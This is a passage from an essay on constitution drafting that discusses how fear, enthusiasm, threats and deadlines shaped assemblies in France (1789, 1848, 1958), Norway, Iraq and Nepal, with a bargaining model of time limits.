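Bad news from the provinces reached Versailles in two surges, around 28 July and 2 August. On 3 August a committee of the assembly proposed a stern resolution that no pretext could justify refusing to pay taxes or feudal dues. The assembly sent it back for redrafting. On the evening of 4 August the committee returned with a text almost as harsh.

The first speaker, the Vicomte de Noailles, argued that the assembly should meet the peasants with concessions. *The night of August 4, 1789* (Elster, 2007) describes how the Breton Club, a group of radical deputies, orchestrated the seemingly spontaneous evening. The club also benefited, through luck or intimidation, from a change of president. On 1 August the assembly had elected the cautious Jacques Guillaume Thouret, with 406 votes against 402 for Sieyès. Thouret stepped down, most accounts say because of death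 threats from Paris, and the assembly replaced him with Isaac Le Chapelier, a member of the club. When deputies asked Le Chapelier to enforce the assembly's rules against haste, he did not respond.

After Noailles spoke, deputy after deputy offered to give up a privilege. They proposed to end the lords' exclusive hunting rights and private courts, the tithe, the sale of public offices, and the tax privileges of towns and provinces. By the end of the night the assembly had voted unanimously to abolish nearly the whole system of privilege.

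The detailed terms were less generous, since peasants would have to buy their way out of most feudal dues. On 4 August the assembly intended the same for the tithe. Markoff writes that many noble deputies habitually renounced something in sweeping terms and then added definitions that took much of it back. In the final decrees of 11 August, the assembly abolished the tithe without compensation but still required peasants to buy their way out of rents.

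### What moved the deputies

On 7 August the Comte de Ferrières, a deputy for the nobility, wrote to his wife telling her to sell his sheep and oxen for cash at any price, and to secretly move the money and papers from his castle to their house in Poitiers. Three days later he told her to leave with their daughters, even if the harvest suffered. By the middle of the month he was taking back some of these instructions. Elster sees in this the typical course of visceral fear, which makes people act at once and change their minds when it fades. This is the kind of evidence a fair test requires, because it doesn't depend on judging whether Ferrières's beliefs were rational. But the letters date from after the vote and concern his property, so Elster can only infer that the same fear influenced what he did in the assembly.

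Other deputies had calm reasons to prefer concessions. The socialist historian Jean Jaurès pointed out that repression would have required either the King's army or the new town militias. Using the army would have returned power to the King, who had brought up troops against the assembly a few weeks before. The militias would have set the townspeople against the peasants, when the Revolution depended mainly on those two groups. A deputy could switch from repression to concessions in a day for these reasons alone, without panicking.

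Elster's better evidence for emotion is the deputies' haste and later regret. The assembly ignored its week-old rule requiring discussion of such proposals on three separate days. One deputy defended this by saying that such feelings could not change, which is an example of the hot-cold empathy gap. Many deputies soon had regrets. Elster argues that calm men would have taken more time and had nothing to regret. The argument about regret is weaker than the one about haste, because a man who calmly makes large concessions for peace may also regret them when he learns that the fighting had already stopped.

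Markoff's figures show that unrest in the countryside had already fallen before news of the decrees could have arrived, and that it did not flare up again afterwards. In his later paper, Elster calls the hope of calming the peasants wishful thinking, arguing that concessions made under pressure tend to produce more demands. Tocqueville had argued that when people see one abuse end, they find the remaining ones harder to bear. No such escalation followed in the short run. The decrees may have had no effect or may have helped to keep the peace, but the figures don't show that the deputies were wrong to hope.

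Enthusiasm certainly played some part. Some parish priests gave up actual income, and a newspaper run by the deputy Mirabeau described a contest in generosity and a noble intoxication. Elster thinks most deputies wanted to look public-spirited, and above all no less so than their neighbours. Many of the gifts also cost the givers little. Noailles offered to end feudal rights that brought him no income, but left alone the royal pensions he lived on. The Marquis de Foucauld, who had no pension, proposed abolishing pensions.

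Some offers seem to have been made in revenge. After the bishop of Chartres proposed abolishing the nobles' hunting rights, the Duc du Châtelet reportedly told the men beside him that he would take the bishop's tithe in return, and he then proposed abolishing the tithe. Elster somewhat doubts the story because two memoirists put these events in the opposite order, but he finds too many examples of this sort to dismiss.

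The unanimity was partly false. Mirabeau stayed away because he foresaw how the evening would go and didn't want to lose his popularity by resisting. A week later the clergy spent a day fighting for compensation for the tithe, then gave it up the next morning without a dissenting vote. The deputy Adrien Duquesnoy wrote in his journal that fear of violence in Paris must have changed their minds overnight.

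Duquesnoy's account changed within a week, however. His diary entry for 5 August is full of enthusiasm, but on 11 August he wrote that fear and vengeance had been the main motives. Elster trusts the later entry because Duquesnoy had calmed down by then. That is reasonable, but a week of bitter argument can also distort a memory, and much of the other testimony comes from nobles and clergymen who had lost a great deal. Tocqueville thought that fear and enthusiasm had combined in proportions nobody could determine, and Elster agrees.

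### The drafting committee of 1848

Tocqueville experienced such a mixture as a deputy in 1848. That February a revolution in Paris overthrew King Louis Philippe, and voters elected a new constituent assembly. On 15 May a crowd invaded its chamber. Four days later a committee of eighteen deputies, including Tocqueville, began to draft a constitution. It produced a first draft on 19 June. On 23 June workers raised barricades across eastern Paris, and the army crushed their uprising within days. The committee presented its final report on 30 August.

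Tocqueville recalled in his memoirs that the assembly constantly pressed the committee to finish. He thought fear of events outside and the enthusiasm of the moment did the most to deprive the committee's members of their freedom of mind. Revolutionary ideas pushed even the members least open to them further than they meant to go, and sometimes in a different direction, without their quite noticing.

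Elster says that the first draft reflected a visceral fear of offering the workers too little and the final one a visceral fear of offering them too much. The June draft did promise a right to work, and the final constitution promised only help for the needy. But the workers had lost a battle in the meantime, so even a calm bargainer would have offered them less. The evidence that emotion caused the change is therefore mainly Tocqueville's testimony. He was a conservative who disliked the revolution, which might have led him to exaggerate. But he was describing his own committee, and he had little to gain by saying that it could not think clearly.

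The assembly's treatment of the presidency gives proposition 3 better support. The deputies decided that the people should elect the president directly, although voters would very likely choose Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the emperor's nephew, whom most of the deputies detested. They voted down Jules Grévy's proposal that the assembly itself choose and dismiss the head of the executive. On the last day of debate, worried about a coup, they added an article saying that a president who dissolved the assembly would automatically lose his office and that citizens must refuse to obey him. Bonaparte won the election and carried out a coup in 1851. The deputies had seen the danger clearly and still relied on an article to stop it, which Elster calls wishful thinking, though he also suggests that they may have been too proud to look afraid.

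### Threats and warnings

When the parties in an assembly can back their demands with troops, crowds and foreign allies, a party with few votes can get its way by making it dangerous for the others to refuse.

Parties in a constituent assembly can use threats or warnings. Someone making a threat says he will do harm unless he gets what he wants, while someone giving a warning says harm will follow from causes outside his control. The same event can be presented as either. In Philadelphia, according to Madison's notes, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the union, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". He added that he did not mean to intimidate anyone. A few days later Gouverneur Morris said that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and a colleague explained that Morris was only predicting the results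 of anarchy.

Speakers have good reasons to present a threat as a warning. An open threat insults the listeners and shows that the speaker has run out of arguments, while a warning can pass for friendly advice. Listeners may also doubt that a speaker would carry out a threat, but they only need to judge whether a warning is likely to come true. Asking whether the speaker could prevent the harm he describes helps distinguish a threat from a warning.

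On 23 June 1789 Louis XVI openly threatened to dissolve the assembly if the deputies opposed his programme, and he ordered them to leave the hall. The third estate stayed. Crowds protested, there were signs that the soldiers would not fire on them, and on 27 June the King gave way. He had meanwhile begun to send for regiments he thought more reliable.

Mirabeau answered on 8 July by warning that the soldiers might side with their fellow citizens, and that their presence might cause the riots they had come to prevent. He was right, but his speech may have helped make the warning come true. Elster suggests that it led the court to hurry its plans. The King dismissed his popular finance minister, Jacques Necker, on 11 July, four days earlier than planned and before all the troops had arrived. Angry at the news, Parisians went looking for guns and gunpowder, and on 14 July they took the Bastille.

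The deputies may not have been only warning the King. On 15 July one of them, Antoine Barnave, wrote to friends in Grenoble that the same movement would occur in every province and that he and his colleagues were coordinating it, which, if true, would make their warnings threats. But Lefebvre found that many towns had organised their resistance before any such letter could have reached them, so Barnave probably claimed more control than he had.

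During the summer the crowd began to gain power over individual deputies. The assembly usually voted by standing or remaining seated, but a minority could generally obtain a roll call. Spectators then wrote down how each man had voted, and lists of names circulated in Paris and in the deputies' home districts. In September, by Elster's account, the deputies favoured an absolute royal veto over laws in a standing vote, then rejected it in a roll call. Trophime-Gérard de Lally-Tollendal, who wanted a second chamber of parliament, wrote that some members had told him they did not want their wives and children to have their throats cut.

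Much of this testimony comes from the losing side, but the assembly's elections for its own president provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memoirs. Those ballots were secret, and moderates did much better in them than in open votes on policy. Intimidation is the more natural explanation, though some deputies may have liked having a moderate as president while disagreeing with his politics.

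Proposition 3 does not cover this kind of damage. A deputy who changes his vote to protect his family may have judged the danger accurately, but the assembly still loses the benefit of his opinion. Threats can therefore spoil a drafting process even when every drafter is thinking clearly, which gives the first paradox some support that doesn't depend on Elster's psychological claims.

Threats can also backfire. Elster notes that the King's soldiers angered Parisians without frightening them. In December 1989, as crowds protested outside parliament, a camera caught Bulgaria's president, Petar Mladenov, saying that the tanks should come. He later had to resign.

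### France, 1958

In 1958 soldiers again put pressure on a French assembly, and this time it gave in. Algeria was then legally part of France, and the army had been fighting an independence movement there since 1954. On 13 May parliament was about to approve a new prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, whom the European settlers in Algeria suspected of wanting to negotiate. A crowd of settlers stormed the government's headquarters in Algiers. Army officers joined the rebels in a Committee of Public Safety and soon called for the return of Charles de Gaulle, who had led the Free French in the Second World War and had been out of office since January 1946. On 15 May de Gaulle announced he was ready to take on the powers of the Republic.

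On 24 May paratroopers from Algeria landed in Corsica and took control of it. Officers were also preparing a landing near Paris. Pflimlin resigned on 28 May, and President René Coty told parliament that he would resign too if it refused de Gaulle. On 1 June the National Assembly made de Gaulle prime minister by 329 votes to 224. Pierre Mendès France, a former prime minister, voted against him and said that he could not accept a vote forced by insurrection and the threat of a military coup. On 3 June parliament passed a law allowing de Gaulle's government to draft a new constitution.

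Elster describes this power as virtually unconstrained, which is a little too strong. The law set five conditions:

- All power had to come from universal suffrage.
- The executive and the legislature had to be separate.
- The government had to answer to parliament.
- The courts had to be independent.
- The constitution had to provide for relations with the overseas peoples associated with France.

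The government also had to consult a committee, two-thirds of whose members came from parliament, and put the text to a referendum. These conditions ruled out a dictatorship and an American-style system in which the legislature cannot dismiss the government. But parliament gave up any vote on the text.

In a speech at Bayeux in June 1946, de Gaulle had called for a head of state who stood above the parties, was chosen by a body much wider than parliament, and appointed the government. That year's drafters rejected his advice and wrote a constitution that left parliament dominant. In the summer of 1958, his justice minister, Michel Debré, and a small group of ministers and lawyers put much of the Bayeux plan into the new constitution. About 80,000 electors, most of them local councillors, would choose the president, who could dissolve the lower house and take special powers in an emergency.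 On 28 September, about four-fifths of those voting in mainland France approved the constitution.

De Gaulle later said he had foreseen paratroopers in Paris, members of parliament in the Seine and a general strike, and had decided to step in before it came to that. By this account, he had only warned of a danger that others had created. But the officers wanted him in power, and on 27 May he publicly told the armed forces to obey their commanders, which suggests he thought he could restrain them. If a man can stop a coup and also benefits from the fear of it, his warnings work much like threats. Historians still disagree about how far he encouraged the officers.

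Elster finds it reasonable to assume that some members of parliament feared for their lives and that visceral fear affected their votes. He thinks the landing in Corsica mattered because it made the danger believable when rumours could not. However, he has no letters like those of Ferrières to support this, and 224 members voted against de Gaulle. Those who voted for de Gaulle could also have reasoned calmly that the government had lost control of the army and that only he could regain it.

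The most likely sign of distorted judgement is the hope, which Elster attributes to the members, that de Gaulle would solve the Algerian problem and then go home, like Cincinnatus, the Roman general who returned to his farm. De Gaulle did end the war in Algeria, but he stayed in office until 1969. Members who remembered the Bayeux speech should have doubted that he would design a strong presidency and leave it to someone else. Still, he had voluntarily given up power in 1946, so the hope was not absurd.

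### Keeping troops and crowds away

Elster concludes from the events of 1789 that a constituent assembly should meet away from the capital, unless it can keep its proceedings completely secret, and away from large bodies of troops. The French deputies came to see the danger from troops, and their constitution of 1791 forbade the King to bring soldiers within about 60 kilometres of the legislature without its consent.

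Following one of these rules without the other can be dangerous. In July 1789 the nearness of Paris protected the assembly from the King's regiments. In September a group of moderates and royalists proposed moving it to Compiègne or Soissons. The moderates wanted to escape the crowd, but the move would also have removed the assembly's only defence against the army, which was what the royalists wanted. The King rejected the proposal. In October a crowd brought him to Paris, and the assembly soon followed.

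Germany's constituent assembly of 1919 met in the small town of Weimar to get away from the street fighting in Berlin, the capital, but it still needed soldiers to guard it. An assembly that moves to avoid crowds may have to trust whoever commands the troops nearby.

Choosing where an assembly meets is also a way to influence its result. Before the Estates-General met, the Queen and the minister of justice wanted to hold it in a town far from Paris because they feared the city's agitators. Necker wanted Paris because he thought its financial market would moderate the deputies.

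In his 1995 essay Elster also recommends that committees work in secret and that the full assembly debate in public. Drafters who meet in secret can change their minds without embarrassment, but they can also trade favours that harm the public. Public debate forces them to give reasons that other people could accept, but it also tempts them to show off and lets crowds see who opposed them. Elster concedes in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* that publicity can both weaken interest and strengthen passion, and that the designer of an assembly may not know how to balance the two effects.

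Secrecy is also easier for some assemblies than for others. The 55 delegates in Philadelphia kept their debates secret. France had more than a thousand deputies. When one of them, Pierre-Victor Malouet, proposed in May 1789 to exclude outsiders, another replied that the citizens in the galleries were the deputies' masters.

Elster's mixture still leaves representatives open to threats, because they cast the decisive votes in public, where people making lists of names can see them. An assembly could prevent this by debating in public and voting by secret ballot. But citizens could then not check how their representatives had voted, which is a serious drawback when the decision is meant to last for generations. Secrecy also does little to reduce fear of what is happening in the streets. In 1848 Tocqueville and his colleagues knew well what was going on outside their committee room.

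### The case for passion

These remedies are based on the assumption that drafters do better without strong emotion, which several scholars dispute. The legal theorist Jed Rubenfeld argues in *Freedom and Time* (2001) that having passionate people write constitutions is generally desirable. In *Constitutional Sentiments* (2011), the Hungarian constitutional scholar András Sajó holds that emotions such as fear and compassion help create and sustain constitutions and rights. The political scientist Nathan Brown, in *Reason, Interest, Rationality, and Passion in Constitution Drafting* (2008), rejects the ideal of a process governed by reason and free of interest and passion.

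One argument on their side is that passion gives people courage. A cautious deputy who weighed his chances on 23 June 1789 might well have left the hall when the King told him to. Elster's Norwegian case also supports this argument. After a war of less than three weeks in the summer of 1814, the Norwegians had to accept the Swedish king, but they kept virtually every clause of their constitution that did not concern independence. Elster says contemporaries and historians agree that sober negotiators would have obtained much less, so a wildly unrealistic belief got Norway a better constitution than an accurate one would have. Norway was also lucky, since a longer war would have ended in defeat and a much worse constitution on Swedish terms.

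Passion can also support public spirit. Elster's definition of enthusiasm includes a belief in a public or moral purpose, so an enthusiast shares at least the aims of an impartial drafter. Impartiality doesn't give anyone the energy to sit through months of committee work. Elster remarks that a drafter may be free of both passion and self-interest and not care about the task.

A further objection is that pure reason is flawed even as an ideal. Drafters can learn from a minority's fear of the majority which protections it needs, and if they treat that fear as a distortion, they may leave the protections out. They also need to hear about interests, because a constitution has to work among groups that want different things, and those groups can't easily reach a settlement they will all keep if they aren't allowed to say what they want.

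Elster has moved some way towards his critics. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* he says that passion need not play only a negative role, and that drafters may appeal to their own interests if they allow others to do the same. He also warns against assuming that bad collective decisions come mainly from passion, because calm people make systematic mistakes too. The French drafters of 1958 may have made such a mistake when they discussed what is now Article 49(3), which lets a government stake its survival on a bill. Debré said that governments would use the clause only in exceptional circumstances, and Paul Reynaud, a former prime minister, called it a paper wall that would have no effect. The clause became one of the government's main tools for passing laws.

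He also grants that Rubenfeld may well be right about societies as deeply divided as France in 1789, where only passion could overcome the interests that stood in the way. But he still objects, following Kant, that although nothing great has ever happened without enthusiasm, enthusiasts are bad at working out how to reach their goals. The decrees of August 1789 fit this description fairly well. In one night the deputies ended privileges that had survived years of attempts at reform, but the terms of their plan to compensate the owners of feudal rents lasted less than four years.

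## Time pressure and ways to gain time

The French deputies who abolished feudal privileges on the night of 4 August 1789 hurried because of what they felt, which is what Elster means by urgency. Nothing required them to finish before morning. The Norwegians who wrote a constitution in the spring of 1814 did have a deadline, because Sweden's army would soon return from the war against Napoleon. In any negotiation, one side may also lose more than the other from each month without agreement, even if that side is calm and nobody has set a deadline.

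These pressures need different remedies. A cooling-off period may help an excited assembly, but it is dangerous for one that expects an invasion. A later deadline helps drafters who need time to think, but it hurts whichever side loses more by waiting.

Elster also distinguishes urgency from impatience. An impatient person wants a reward soon, while a person feeling urgency wants to *act* soon, even if the results will take years. The main harm of urgency is that people stop gathering information, including information that might have corrected their wishful thinking.

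However, haste can be rational, though a sensible shortcut can long outlast the emergency that justified it. In 1774 the First Continental Congress, a meeting of delegates from the American colonies, gave each colony one vote. Weighting votes by population or wealth would have required figures that Congress did not have and could not quickly get, and it recorded this as its reason. Elster thinks it would have been irrational to go looking for the figures. But the Articles of Confederation kept the rule, and by 1787 the small states were defending equal votes as a matter of fairness. Each state still has two senators, whatever its population.

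Drafters in a hurry can also miss faults in their text. Elster's example is Germany's Weimar constitution, which an assembly adopted in 1919 after six months of work, while also passing ordinary laws and coping with violence at home and pressure from abroad. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures but required him to withdraw them if the Reichstag, the elected chamber, demanded it. Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag. Together, the two articles let him threaten to dissolve any Reichstag that tried to overrule him. President Hindenburg used them this way in July 1930. Elster thinks calm and methodical drafters might have noticed the problem. But many of the drafters wanted a strong president as a counterweight to parliament, so they might have kept both articles anyway.

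### Rules meant to slow an assembly down

Many French deputies knew that the British parliament read a bill several times before passing it, and they wanted a similar protection against impulsive decisions. On 28 July 1789 the assembly adopted standing orders under which nobody could discuss a proposal on the day it was made, unless the assembly decided it was urgent. Legislative and constitutional proposals also had to be discussed on three separate days, a requirement the assembly skipped on 4 August.

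The Comte d'Antraigues complained to his constituents that the assembly had destroyed its wisest rules to pass the decrees of 4 August. When the Marquis de Foucauld objected on 6 August that the rules had been broken, one reply was that a burst of patriotism does not need three days.

The Norwegian assembly broke its own rule even faster. On 12 April 1814 it decided not to discuss any subject that had not been announced the day before. According to Elster, on 16 April it adopted a proposal made that day, over the objections of several speakers. He compares the assembly to an angry man who forgets his rule of counting to ten.

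In both assemblies, the members bound by the delay rule could also waive it. The Norwegian assembly wrote a much stronger delay into the constitution. One parliament had to propose an amendment, and only a two-thirds majority of the next parliament, after an election, could adopt it. An excited majority could not waive this rule by shouting down its opponents, because it had to win an election first. Even so, in November 1814, less than a year after the rule was written, parliament amended the constitution without waiting for an election because the settlement with Sweden was too urgent.

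A constituent assembly cannot usually hold an election in the middle of its work, but it can make its rules harder to waive, for example by letting any third of the members insist on the full delay. Such a rule would have let the cautious deputies of 1789 do more than complain, but only if the assembly's president had been willing to enforce it, and on 4 August he was not.

### Norway, 1814

Christian Frederik, the Danish prince whom the Norwegians elected king, was already governing Norway when the Treaty of Kiel gave it to Sweden. He started a revolt while Bernadotte, the Swedish crown prince, was still away at war. According to the Storting, Norway's parliament, he first meant to proclaim himself absolute king by right of inheritance, but the idea found little support. On 16 February he met a group of influential Norwegians at Eidsvoll, north of the capital, and agreed to be elected king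 instead, with a national assembly to follow.

The 112 representatives arrived on 10 April. None came from the far north, because there had been no time to hold elections there and bring the winners south. The independence party and the smaller union party clashed on the first day of debate over a speech thanking Christian Frederik for his efforts, according to Eidsvoll 1814's *The constituent assembly*.

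The assembly finished its constitution in a little over five weeks and elected Christian Frederik king on 17 May. Elster says the members did not find out whether independence was possible partly because they were enthusiastic and partly because they needed to finish before Bernadotte came back. Time pressure alone can't explain this, because the members of the union party had no more time than the others and still judged the situation correctly. Christian Frederik had also sent an envoy to London to ask for support, and the British refused.

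The drafters could work quickly partly because Christian Magnus Falsen, who chaired the constitutional committee, had prepared a full draft with Johan Gunder Adler before the assembly met. A book summary from the University of Oslo (2013) attributes the speed and success of the work to the intellectual environment in Copenhagen, where the leading members had studied. They had read many of the same books and could borrow from foreign constitutions without arguing about first principles.

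Bernadotte attacked in late July. On 14 August, at Moss, the two sides agreed to a ceasefire under which Christian Frederik would give up the throne and Sweden would accept the Eidsvoll constitution, with whatever changes a union required. Science Norway, a research news site, points out that, strictly speaking, the constitution that lasted is therefore the one parliament amended on 4 November, and that its loose wording later made it easier to reinterpret. The king in Stockholm had no veto over constitutional changes, which over time gave the Norwegians the upper hand.

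The Norwegians' unrealistic enthusiasm may have helped them get these terms, as Elster argues, but Bernadotte's hurry probably mattered too. The great powers were about to meet in Vienna to settle Europe's borders, and he wanted Norway settled before anyone could reopen the question. Although his army was stronger, he had more to lose from a long campaign. If he had been able to wait, a completed constitution might have given the Norwegians very little protection.

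### What patience is worth

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in 1982 that shows how much impatience can matter in bargaining. Two sides divide a gain worth 1. Side 1 proposes a division. Side 2 accepts it or makes a counterproposal in the next round, and they alternate until they agree. Each side has a patience factor, d, between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a share received one round later is worth 90 percent of the same share received now.

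Let x be the share that side 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that side 2 keeps when it proposes. Side 1 only has to offer side 2 as much as waiting for its own turn would be worth, so 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1·x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If side 1 proposes first and both sides have a patience factor of 0.9, side 1 gets a share of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If side 2's factor falls to 0.6, side 1 gets 0.4/0.46, or about 0.87. This advantage comes mainly from patience, since side 2's share would rise only from 0.13 to 0.22 if it proposed first.

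This supports the reasoning in Elster's 1995 essay that an assembly should work under a time limit so that no group can get its way by delaying. But a time limit also gives an advantage to whoever makes the last offer. Suppose bargaining ends after a fixed number of rounds and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. Whoever makes the offer in the last round can demand almost everything, and both sides take this into account from the start. With patience factors of 0.9 and 0.6, the shares are as follows.

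| Time limit | Patient side (proposes first) | Impatient side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Two rounds, impatient side makes the last offer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Three rounds, patient side makes the last offer | 0.94 | 0.06 |

So a time limit can protect the impatient side or weaken its position, depending on who controls the agenda at the end. The outcome if talks fail matters just as much. If one side would be content with the existing arrangements, the other has to offer it a deal at least as good, and a deadline then favours the side that minds failure least. Elster's advice is therefore incomplete, because whoever sets the limit should also decide who may make the final proposal and choose a fallback that hurts the main parties about equally.

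In the model, two sides know each other's patience and agree in the first round. Real assemblies can be stuck for years, partly because the parties misjudge one another. Jackson adds in *What's in a name?* that a minority may expect more influence later, because of immigration, birth rates or the hope of foreign help. For such a group, the share on offer grows with time, so a deadline takes away the gain from waiting. The model also leaves out anyone whose consent the others do not need.

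### Iraq, 2005

In March 2004, under the American-led occupation, Iraq's Governing Council signed an interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law. It required an elected National Assembly to write a permanent constitution by 15 August 2005 and voters to decide on it by 15 October. If the assembly needed longer, its president had until 1 August to ask for more time, with majority support. The deadline would then move by six months, once only. If the assembly missed the deadline without asking for more time, it would be dissolved and Iraqis would elect a new one.

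Most Sunni Arabs boycotted Iraq's January 2005 election or were too afraid to vote. Sunni Arabs made up perhaps a fifth of the population but won only about 17 of the 275 seats. The assembly formed a constitutional committee in May, and two of its 55 members were Sunni Arabs. After weeks of negotiation and pressure from the United States, the committee admitted fifteen more Sunni Arabs in early July, about six weeks before the deadline. On 19 July gunmen killed one of the new members and an adviser, and the rest suspended their participation for several days.

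By the end of July the committee had not settled federalism, the control of oil or the role of Islam. Its chairman, Humam Hamoudi, considered asking for an extension. American officials pressed hard against an extension because they hoped a constitution and a new election would weaken the insurgency. The assembly let 1 August pass without requesting one.

A week later the talks moved from the committee to meetings of Shiite and Kurdish party leaders, often in private houses. The Sunni members had no right to attend and complained that they saw texts only after others had agreed on them. On 15 August, shortly before midnight, the assembly amended the interim constitution to give itself seven more days. On 22 August it received a draft but did not vote on it, and the leaders again took more time. On 28 August the assembly heard the text read out, still without a vote, and the Sunni negotiators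 rejected it.

Bargaining continued into September and October. Three days before the referendum, when printed copies of the constitution were already in circulation, party leaders agreed on a further change to win over the Sunni Iraqi Islamic Party. It required the next parliament to set up a committee to propose amendments within four months. About 79 percent of voters approved the constitution on 15 October. In Anbar, a mostly Sunni province, about 97 percent voted no. The committee later produced proposals, but they never reached a referendum.

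The case shows how a time limit can fail to protect a weak party. The fallback, a new election, should have helped the Sunnis by giving them more seats. But the Shiite and Kurdish parties did not need Sunni votes in the assembly, and they could extend the deadline by amending the law that set it. The Kurdish parties were in a particularly good position because they already governed their own region, so failure threatened them less, and they had come with detailed proposals and experienced foreign advisers. When little time is left, people who have a text ready gain an advantage over people who are still working out what they want.

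Six more months might not have brought agreement. The same assembly, with its few Sunni members, would have remained in office, and many Sunnis objected to federalism itself, which the Kurds would not give up. But the extension would have given the fifteen added members more than a few weeks in the committee, and it might have left time for the clauses on oil. The text gives the federal government a role in managing "present" fields but covers new ones in much less detail, and Baghdad and the Kurdish region argued over this for years. The drafters may have left it vague on purpose because they could not agree, rather than because they were rushed. Elster himself thinks that consensus sometimes requires deliberate ambiguity.

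### How long drafting takes

Writing a constitution takes about sixteen months on average, according to an often-quoted figure from the Comparative Constitutions Project's data, but the range is wide and a few very long processes raise the average. The cases below suggest that drafting time is a poor guide to how long a constitution will last.

| Constitution | Time the assembly took | How long the constitution lasted |
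|---|---|---|
| Norway 1814 | About five weeks | Still in force, much amended |
| United States 1787 | Under four months | Still in force |
| France 1848 | About six months | Three years |
| Germany 1919 | About six months | Fourteen years |
| West Germany 1949 | About eight months | Still in force |
| France 1791 | Over two years | Less than a year |

These are famous cases, not a representative sample, and half of them come from the best-known failures in this history. Even in a proper comparison, the effect of drafting time would be hard to isolate, because deep disagreement both slows drafting and makes a constitution more likely to break down. If slowly drafted constitutions proved shorter-lived, the cause might be the disagreement rather than the slowness. Fast drafting could also look better than it is, because an autocrat can have a constitution written in a few weeks and keep it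 in force for as long as he stays in power.

Broader data on process are sparse. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount 2009) collected information on how 460 of the 806 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 were made. A little under half of the processes involved only one kind of institution, such as a constituent assembly or a legislature. Executives took part in 51 percent, but the count does not distinguish a president who wrote the text from one who merely signed it. Any measure of time has a similar problem, because two years of meetings may contain only two weeks of serious bargaining. The Iraqi committee's summer followed this pattern on a smaller scale. Ginsburg and colleagues wrote that many scholars suspect the conditions of drafting matter, but that nobody could say with authority how, or how much.

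A useful study would measure the time between the first full draft and the final vote, and record who was present during that time. It would also compare processes that began with similar levels of conflict. Until someone does this, advice that drafters should take one or two years rests more on judgement than evidence.

### Interim constitutions

One way to gain time is to adopt an interim constitution, as Syria did in 2025, and leave the permanent text to a slower, more representative process. South Africa did this in the 1990s, and Poland governed itself under a "Small Constitution" from 1992 until it completed a full one in 1997.

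Jackson concludes from Elster's first paradox that drafters in a crisis should have more options than a single comprehensive text. Permanence raises the stakes, which can inspire exceptional effort but can also lead a party that fears losing power for good to obstruct the work. An interim constitution, which provides for its own replacement, lowers the stakes somewhat. It doesn't remove them, because it usually sets the procedure for making the final constitution, and sometimes the principles that constitution must follow.

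Charmaine Rodrigues, who has worked on constitutions in conflict-affected countries, makes a similar case, as reported by Christine Bell (2017). Armed groups often will not stop fighting until they know how power will be shared. An interim constitution can give them that assurance quickly, and a second stage can then involve people who were not at the original negotiations. Rodrigues calls the interim constitution a circuit-breaker because each side otherwise sees constitutional reform as its one chance to win everything. She also warns that the first bargain can restrict the second, as the one-vote rule of 1774 did in America. The armed groups that got seats at the start then help decide whether anyone else gets one.

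A provisional constitution may also never be replaced. Libya's constitutional declaration of August 2011 was meant to cover a short transition. An elected assembly approved a draft constitution in July 2017, but rival governments controlled different parts of the country and the referendum did not follow. South Sudan adopted a transitional constitution at independence in 2011 and was still using it fourteen years later, after repeatedly postponing elections. In both countries, the people in office under the temporary arrangements had good reasons to prolong them. An interim constitution reduces the pressure on drafters, but it also takes away some of the will to finish that they need, according to Elster's second paradox.

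These cases are not simply failures of the method, because countries tend to choose interim constitutions when their conflicts are too severe to settle at once. They would probably have had trouble with a permanent text as well. A provisional constitution can also succeed by becoming permanent. West Germany's founders meant the Basic Law to serve only until reunification, but Germany still uses it.

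### Nepal, 2007–2015

Nepal tried nearly everything described so far. Mass protests in April 2006 forced King Gyanendra to give up direct rule, and a peace agreement that November ended a ten-year war between the state and Maoist rebels. An interim constitution followed in January 2007. It did not promise federalism. People in the southern plains, many of them Madhesis, protested so forcefully that the parties amended it within months to include that promise. The amendment committed the future assembly to a federal state before anyone had agreed on the number of provinces, their borders or their names.

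Voters in Nepal elected a constituent assembly of 601 members in April 2008, which also served as the parliament. It abolished the monarchy at its first meeting and had two years to write a constitution. It extended its own term four times, the last after the Supreme Court ruled in November 2011 that it could do so only once more, for at most six months. The assembly expired in May 2012 without a constitution, chiefly because its members could not agree whether to draw provinces around ethnic identity.

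Nepal's deadline was weak because the assembly could move it. Members who missed it also kept their seats and salaries, at least until the court intervened. When the final deadline became binding, the parties still failed to agree. Some of them may have expected to do better in a new assembly. The Nepali Congress and the Communist Party of Nepal (Unified Marxist–Leninist), both sceptical of identity-based provinces, did do better, together winning more than 60 percent of the seats in the November 2013 election.

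The second assembly missed its own target of January 2015. On 25 April an earthquake killed nearly 9,000 people. On 8 June the leaders of four parties, including the Maoists and one Madhesi party, signed a sixteen-point agreement that called for a federation of eight provinces and left the borders to a commission. The Supreme Court objected that the interim constitution required the assembly to settle the borders itself. The parties drew six provinces and then, after protests, seven. Most Madhesi members boycotted the vote on 16 September, when the assembly passed the constitution by 507 votes to 25. It came into force four days later.

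The earthquake may have determined the month in which the deadlock ended more than the content of the agreement. It probably shamed party leaders into cooperating, because the public was angry about the slow relief effort, and gave them an excuse for compromises they had refused earlier. But the balance of seats had already shifted in 2013, and the four parties together had more than the two-thirds they needed. The leaders were also bargaining over who would head the next government.

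After more than seven years of work, the assembly settled the most disputed question in about three months, largely without the people who cared most about it. This speed did harm. More than forty people died in protests in the plains in August and September. Madhesi groups objected to the provincial borders and to the rules on representation and citizenship, and a blockade at the Indian border caused severe shortages of fuel and medicine that lasted into early 2016. Parliament passed a first amendment on representation in January 2016, four months after the constitution took effect.

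In September 2025 another uprising, led by young people angry about corruption and a ban on social media, brought down the government of K. P. Sharma Oli. More than seventy people died, and protesters burned the parliament building. The president appointed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, as interim prime minister and dissolved the lower house. Under the 2015 constitution the prime minister must be a member of that house, which Karki was not, so her appointment went beyond a strict reading of the text. Her government's task was to hold a parliamentary election, which the president set for 5 March 2026, not to write a new constitution. Some protesters wanted larger changes, such as a directly elected head of government, but the existing constitution stayed in force as the framework for pursuing them.

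### Delaying the effects, or preparing early

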